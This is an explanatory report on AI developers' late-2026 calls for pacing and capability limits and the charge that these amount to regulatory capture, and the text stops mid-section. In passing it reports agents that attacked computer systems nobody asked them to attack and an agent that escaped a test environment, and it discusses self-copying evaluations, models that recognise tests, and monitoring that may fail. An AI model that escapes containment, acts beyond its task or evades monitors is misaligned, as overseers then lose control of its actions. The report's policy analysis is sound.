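# AI developers' calls for international safeguards, and the charge of regulatory capture

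## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Since 2023 several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have asked governments to regulate them. Critics reply that the rules would mostly protect the companies asking for them. The two sides clashed on 30 November 2026. That day Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outlined a federal law for the most advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that Amodei's plan was obvious "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

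The developers broadly argue that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, so progress is speeding up, and that making these systems safe takes time that a commercial race does not allow. Amodei wants the industry to slow down, with a law that binds every company. He thinks that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because its benefits are large. Altman and Brockman also worry that even an AI that does exactly what its makers intend might be so far beyond human understanding that people could no longer control it. Altman said that the limits they propose could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

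The critics object for different reasons. Sacks thinks the rules go too far because start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot absorb the fixed costs. The education-technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks OpenAI's rules would achieve nothing, and called them a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to the industry policing itself and to giving so much say to the head of the company that is winning that competition. Other critics argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. Exempting more firms would satisfy Sacks, for example, but would not address Karpf's objections.

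### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The term excludes a firm that adapts a small model to sort a hospital's invoices, and much of the dispute over fairness is about such firms.

Much of the worry concerns *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, taking actions such as running code or using websites. An early example was Auto-GPT, which an outside programmer built in 2023. In May of that year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told senators that it frightened him because it gave AI systems access to source code and the internet (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a case in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

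*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, so that progress speeds itself up. For example, a model might write and test the training code for the next model. Amodei believes that this has driven a sharp acceleration since about the summer of 2026. OpenAI is intentionally pursuing something close to it. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, includes an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. Amodei proposes *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

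Whether safety work keeps up depends on *oversight tools*, the methods people use to learn what a model can do and what it is doing. These include evaluations (tests of a model's abilities and behaviour), monitoring of models in use, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), audits, and incident investigations. One evaluation that Altman described to the Senate checks whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

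An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example. Such models let small firms and researchers work without a frontier developer's permission. They are also hard to regulate, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. VandeHei and Allen counter Sacks's argument for sparing small models by noting that safety advocates have long worried about small systems that anyone can download and customise.

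*Regulatory capture* occurs when officials consistently make or apply regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once decided which airlines could fly which routes. According to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. This protected established carriers from new competitors and left passengers with fewer airlines to choose from.

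People often use "regulatory capture" more loosely, for any rule that a big company can afford and a small one cannot. A better word for that is *entrenchment*, which happens when rules make it harder for new or smaller firms to challenge the leading ones. Sacks's point about fixed costs describes entrenchment. Entrenchment could happen even under an honest regulator that no company controls, so evidence of it is not by itself evidence of capture.

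### How the argument began

Altman made the request to Congress on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nuclear power plants need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need one too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take the licence away. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, a set of tests for dangerous abilities that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts.

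The licence was to apply only to models above a certain level, which policy writers now call a *coverage threshold*. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. A more accurate one would be capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents. Small companies, open-source projects and individual researchers would stay below the threshold. Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. The threshold is still in dispute. On 30 November 2026, Sacks objected to a proposed computing threshold that he thought would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

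Senator Dick Durbin found the hearing strange. Many senators had built careers on keeping government out of business, he said, and now companies were telling them "stop me before I innovate again". But the companies did not all want the same thing. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the hearing that no new agency was necessary, and that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones.

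Six days later, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever extended the idea internationally in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. An AI counterpart could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use might make this enforceable. The three also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year, which amounts to pacing.

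They wanted no licences or audits below a significant capability threshold, and judged the risks of the systems then in use to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. By their own account, the new regime would not have applied to what OpenAI was selling at the time, so the company had little to lose by proposing it. The regime would also have left small competitors alone, which counts against the claim that its purpose was to burden them.

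A much shorter statement followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei also signed. *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, a post published that day, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta had.

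The charge of capture followed within months. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting a regulatory capture of the AI industry. Meta also had a stake, since it was giving away the weights of its models and strict licensing could have made that harder.

Amodei now says that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so developers would have had little to study in the time they gained. Amodei thinks current models offer a great deal to study, which is why the proposal now concerns the next training run rather than some future system. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared on 12 September 2026, and AI company leaders signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen noted that there was still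 no new law at the start of December.

### Danger, remedy and motive

People on both sides tend to argue at once about whether the danger is real, whether the proposed rule would reduce it, and whether the proposer gains from the rule. Any combination of answers to these questions is possible.

The extinction statement, for example, addresses only the danger. It proposes no rule, so a reader can accept all of it and still oppose a licensing agency. Sacks's position in September 2026 was mostly about the remedy. He held that product liability, the law that lets people sue over harmful products, should discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Karpf's observation that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public is about motive, and it would be equally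 true whether AI were harmless or about to escape control.

The argument has been partly about motive from the start. At the 2023 hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether his job paid well, and Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. He described his own finances but didn't address whether OpenAI would do better if its competitors needed a licence.

A company can profit from a rule that also serves the public, so its profit alone is not a reason to oppose the rule. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is an example. DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere, but DuPont resisted restrictions for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and a year later governments agreed on them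 in the Montreal Protocol. DuPont stood to profit because it was well placed to develop and sell the more expensive substitutes, and the treaty also bound its competitors. Countries phased out the gases under the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

However, plenty of the evidence on ozone did not depend on DuPont. The British Antarctic Survey reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. By contrast, AI companies often have their most capable models for some time before anyone else can examine them, so a claim about what such a model can do may rest on its developer's word. The developer's motive does not prove the claim false, but it is a good reason to want confirmation from someone with no stake in the answer, and to trust the claim less until then.

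### Tests for a call for rules

Anyone who has to judge a developer's call for regulation can put the following tests to it.

1. Read what the company actually asks for: which firms the rule would cover, what they would have to do, and whether anyone could compel them.
2. Ask whether AI capabilities really are outrunning the oversight tools, and how much of the evidence comes from outside the company.
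3. Ask why the company cannot simply slow down by itself, and whether an agreement between companies, or between countries, could hold.
4. Work out who would pay for the rule. Look especially at small firms and at people who publish or build on open-weight models.
5. Compare the public request with what the company's lobbyists ask for, and with what the company does when no law obliges it.
6. Check whether warnings of catastrophe take time, money or political attention away from people whom AI is harming now.
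7. Find out who would check the developers, who would pay the checkers, and what they could do if a company refused to let them in.
8. Then judge each proposed rule separately, because the same bill can contain a useful audit and a needless barrier to competitors.

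## What the developers are asking for

In requests published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for safeguards that keep up with AI capabilities. Anthropic wants a law that would let the US government stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model, while OpenAI wants an agreement among the developers themselves. Such proposals can differ in who sets the standard, which companies it covers, what triggers a duty, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that breaks the rule.

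### From testing models to slowing research

Anthropic's first detailed request of the year was for outside testing of AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that politics moves far too slowly for a technology that had gone in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He modelled his proposal on aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. As *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises the plan, outside testers would check every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and the ability to automate AI research. The government could block an unsafe release. Amodei thought President Trump's executive order on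 AI should have made the tests mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

This was close to what Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023. Both plans treat a model as a product that needs approval before customers get it. But a rule about releases doesn't stop a company from using a new model internally for months before selling it, including to build the next one.

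In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier developers have signed, warned that automated research might accelerate AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but argued that society may need the option and that the tools to exercise it do not exist. The signatories include Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence, and Shengjia Zhao, who added that pacing works only if countries do it together and that a bad version could make things worse.

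Amodei's essay of 12 September turned this into a plan with three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
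3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for the first step, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to that step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies. The second step needs government help because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. The third is the hardest, and Amodei did not want the first two to wait for it. The aim was to gain perhaps a year or two for alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

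By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed to the plan (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company sells the chips that AI developers train on, had come out against slowing down. The plan was easy to agree to, though, because its three steps gave no figure for how fast was too fast, and only the first gave companies something to do immediately. Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

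### Anthropic's five principles for a law

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the federal law Amodei outlined in November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A bill would have to define “at or near the frontier” with a number or a test, and much of the argument about small firms depends on which one Congress picks.

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It would look at alignment, at its ability to monitor the model, and at security. It would also disclose serious incidents publicly, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
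2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test each frontier model for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to accept them, which would make September's voluntary step compulsory.
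4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The biggest change from June is that a company would have legal duties from the day training began, whether or not it meant to sell the model.

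The second principle would give officials a great deal of power, and Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that they cannot use it arbitrarily or in secret. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects disputed judgement calls under any procedure, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still wants the government to have the power, arguing that companies cannot be neutral judges of the risks and benefits of their own work.

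Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the fifth principle and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could in principle check such a cap by counting chips. Amodei's version requires someone to decide whether safety has improved enough to match a given gain in capability, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

Amodei also took positions on preemption and liability, which matter to anyone who suspects capture. Under *preemption*, a federal law prevents states from making their own laws on the same subject. A company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation might accept a weak federal law in exchange for preemption. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also argued that complying with the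 law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that a company that fails to take reasonable care should pay for the harm it causes. Unlike Sacks, Amodei wants liability and regulation together.

### The wait before a new model helps build the next

The speed limit is the most novel of the five principles. Parekh thought it was the first proposal of its kind from the head of a frontier developer. Amodei notes that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data, which doesn't alarm Amodei. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, and that model would build another, with no human intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

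The law therefore needs a line somewhere in between, and Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company finished training a much more capable model on 1 March, it could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable until a date between 30 April and 30 May. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company could continue its research with older models and use the new one for other purposes, such as finding security flaws. Its safety staff would have two or three months to study the new model before it began to influence its successor.

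Lifland and colleagues modelled the effect of this rule, assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, however small. In their median result, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are rough estimates from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the wait and wants it to be longer.

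The assumption about small improvements is generous to the proposal. Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that no single step was significant. A statute would have to rule out that argument, perhaps by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For that period it will not use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though staff working on safety and security can use it. Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was nearly speechless at how little this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic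 is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared the whole approach to easing off the accelerator slightly while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland was less critical and saw some value in practising, estimating that 14 days, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks.

### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman's post is much shorter and more abstract. Its first principle, as quoted by Downes, is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Its second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman present this as a way to continue building AI, which they consider imperative for science,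 business and national security, while keeping people in charge.

Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared, because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. They cite OpenAI's experience. In September, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and they say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

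Constantin noticed that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. The post does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. It leaves society to decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a little more concrete in an essay published eight days earlier. Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. The essay's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software check the reasoning a model writes out before answering for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring and other current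 methods to become less reliable as models improve.

The table compares the proposals. It omits the July statement because the signatories asked for research into tools and did not propose a rule.

| | Who sets the standard | Who is covered | What triggers a duty | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Government | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Release of a model | Outside testers | Government can block the release |
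| Anthropic, 12 September | Developers in democracies, with government support; later, agreements between states | Frontier developers | None for evaluators, whose access is continuous; no limit on pace given | Embedded evaluators | Evaluators report incidents; the three steps name no penalty |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Congress, with some discretion for an agency | Companies at or near the frontier | Start of training, internal use, a large gain in capability, or a capability threshold | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Government can block training, internal use or release; companies remain liable in court |
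| OpenAI, 22 and 30 November | Developers, by agreement | Frontier developers | Reaching a shared limit; **first limit left blank** | **Left blank** | **Left blank** |

### Perplexity, OpenAI's suggested yardstick

A limit on capability needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". (It has nothing to do with the search company of the same name.)

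Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The tester then looks at the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

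where n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities.

If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the average itself, here 1.39, and call it the *log-perplexity* or the *loss*.

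OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards it has used a sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data so that models cannot memorise the answers. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1. These small differences in score correspond to very large differences in what the models can do.

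In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, and that getting better at them is the main source of surprising new abilities. This makes perplexity attractive as a safety measure because it should change whenever the underlying model improves, whereas an ordinary test can only detect an ability that somebody thought to test for. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be.

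Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power, the threshold that Altman called easiest in 2023. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips, so a fixed limit on computing power weakens every year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, who made this point in favour of perplexity.

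The published scores show how soon a limit might take effect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to the 13 models that OpenAI disclosed. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. If the companies wanted a first limit at 0.70, they would have to agree on it quickly.

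### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining* the model learns to predict a huge body of text, and perplexity measures the result. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. A model can improve enormously in this second stage with no change in its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and the Japanese site behind oaoage's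 *Anthropic の研究* (2026) listed the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on capability. A limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equally advanced, and likewise the three Claude models.

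Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change the number without affecting what the model can do, by adjusting the mix of training data or the format of the test. The third is that if an agreement capped pretraining, companies would put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a score of 0.80 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.80 at Anthropic. Kaplan thinks that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A common test text would not completely solve this, because companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/64. If another company's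 system split the same text into six tokens and its model also gave the whole text 1/64, the prediction would be exactly as good, but the perplexity would be 2 instead of 4.

Statisticians can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Until someone does, a per-token limit would bind Anthropic sooner than OpenAI, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to it. That reason doesn't affect Kaplan's first objection, which rests largely on losses that OpenAI published.

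The third objection is a prediction that nobody has tested, because nobody has yet tried a cap. The best available estimate of the effect comes from open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that models with the same perplexity became more capable about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If frontier models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was not confident that they do, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training. Halving the speed would still be a large effect, probably larger than that of Anthropic's waiting period.

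Pachocki had partly anticipated the criticism by proposing limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" in the essay. Kaplan does not reject shared measures and suggests combining several, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief reported that Pachocki, in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, again called for developers to agree on a stopping point.

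The two men therefore disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity. Combining it with capability tests makes sense because the two have different weaknesses. Perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, while capability tests miss abilities nobody thought to test and can mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. However, OpenAI's first principle is about how capable AI becomes relative to people. Neither measure has a built-in comparison with human ability, so nobody can tell from a perplexity of 2.0, for example, whether people can still supervise the model.

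Who does the measuring also matters. If each company scores itself on private code, competitors and governments cannot check the result. If everyone uses one published text, it may end up in the training data and make the scores meaningless. An outside body could keep a secret text and run the test, but it would need access to the companies' unreleased models. Kaplan's post mentions evaluators embedded in the companies, and The Rupture Brief found no outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays.

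### Law or agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI now agree on more than they did a year ago. Both want to keep building more capable systems, want progress beyond some point to depend on safeguards, and think a company that slows down alone will fall behind. Google DeepMind's Hassabis backed the September plan, so the company supports some coordinated slowdown, but it is unclear how much of November's law it would accept.

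The developers disagree most clearly about whether safeguards should be compulsory. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk even if the rest behave well (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Anthropic's voluntary steps are meant to precede a law and show that one is practicable. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman ask every frontier developer to commit never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. They also want the companies to agree on the limits, but their post includes no way to enforce either commitment.

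OpenAI's own reasoning suggests the need for a stronger agreement, with somebody to check compliance and a penalty for breaking it. If OpenAI lost ground to competitors by pausing in September, then a competitor that quietly ignored a shared limit would gain ground, and each company would have reason to suspect the others of doing so.

Under Anthropic's plan, the federal government would license testers, set and lengthen the waiting period, and block training runs. Amodei also wants it to tighten controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that a slower American industry does not lose its lead. OpenAI's November essays give the government no comparable role and describe no public body with the power to refuse permission, unlike the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023. This may be a change of emphasis more than of policy, since Altman was still asking governments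 to adopt shared standards at the United Nations in September.

The two plans would not be hard to combine. Amodei's fifth principle depends on capability thresholds and needs a way to define them. OpenAI has published a candidate measure, with 13 data points and a record of what models could do at several of them, but has not named anyone to apply it. Congress could set a threshold using perplexity and the measures Kaplan suggests, and require outside evaluators to do the testing. The companies would then have to accept a limit they had not chosen.

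## Whether capabilities are outrunning the tools for overseeing them

Anthropic and OpenAI both want further progress in AI to depend on safeguards. Their case has three premises, and any of them could be false.

1. **AI capabilities are growing quickly.** Tests in which newer models complete longer and harder work would support this. It would be in doubt if scores rose on benchmarks but not on real work.
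2. **Oversight tools are improving more slowly.** Support would come from evaluations, monitoring and alignment training working less well on newer models than on older ones. If they worked as well or better, the premise would fail.
3. **Serious harm becomes likely once the gap is wide enough.** Incidents that do more damage as models improve would support this. The premise would be weaker if ordinary precautions, such as good computer security, kept the damage small however capable the models became.

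If all three are true, slower progress would give oversight time to catch up, as long as the companies used the time to improve it. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because researchers can express a model's ability in hours of human work but have no comparable unit for oversight. They can, however, check whether a particular oversight tool still works on the newest models.

### How fast capabilities are growing

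The best-known independent measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes to do them.

METR updated the measure on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the exponential trend was continuing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

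The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. That uncertainty matters more for the new tasks, because most of their human times are estimates.

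Even at a steady pace, some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour the difficulty climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent models have kept up the pace on the longer, harder tasks, which makes the trend more impressive than the early part of the curve would suggest.

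Models did worse on the tasks in the new suite that call for judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations that its researchers might use, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI benchmarks, was not surprised. Still, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations; a year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

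#### Results on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), so the October agents did better on these tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

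OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months with frontier agents. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". When OpenAI asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

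The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks such figures undermine the popular charts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, rather than half the time. This was only about 16 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for comparable models were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict.

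This is a good reason not to take "a working week" to mean that an AI agent can replace a researcher for a week. An agent that fails one in five 15-minute tasks needs a lot of supervision. But a company can get value from unreliable agents if it runs many of them and can easily tell which ones succeeded. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers regularly had at least four agents running at once. Naam's figures cast doubt on forecasts that AI will soon do research alone, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that capabilities are growing quickly, since the success rates in the same OpenAI data roughly doubled in seven months.

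AI agents have also improved at freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real paid projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Agents still fail at most projects, but because people were once paid to do this work, the usual criticism that benchmarks are tidier than real work applies less here.

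#### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

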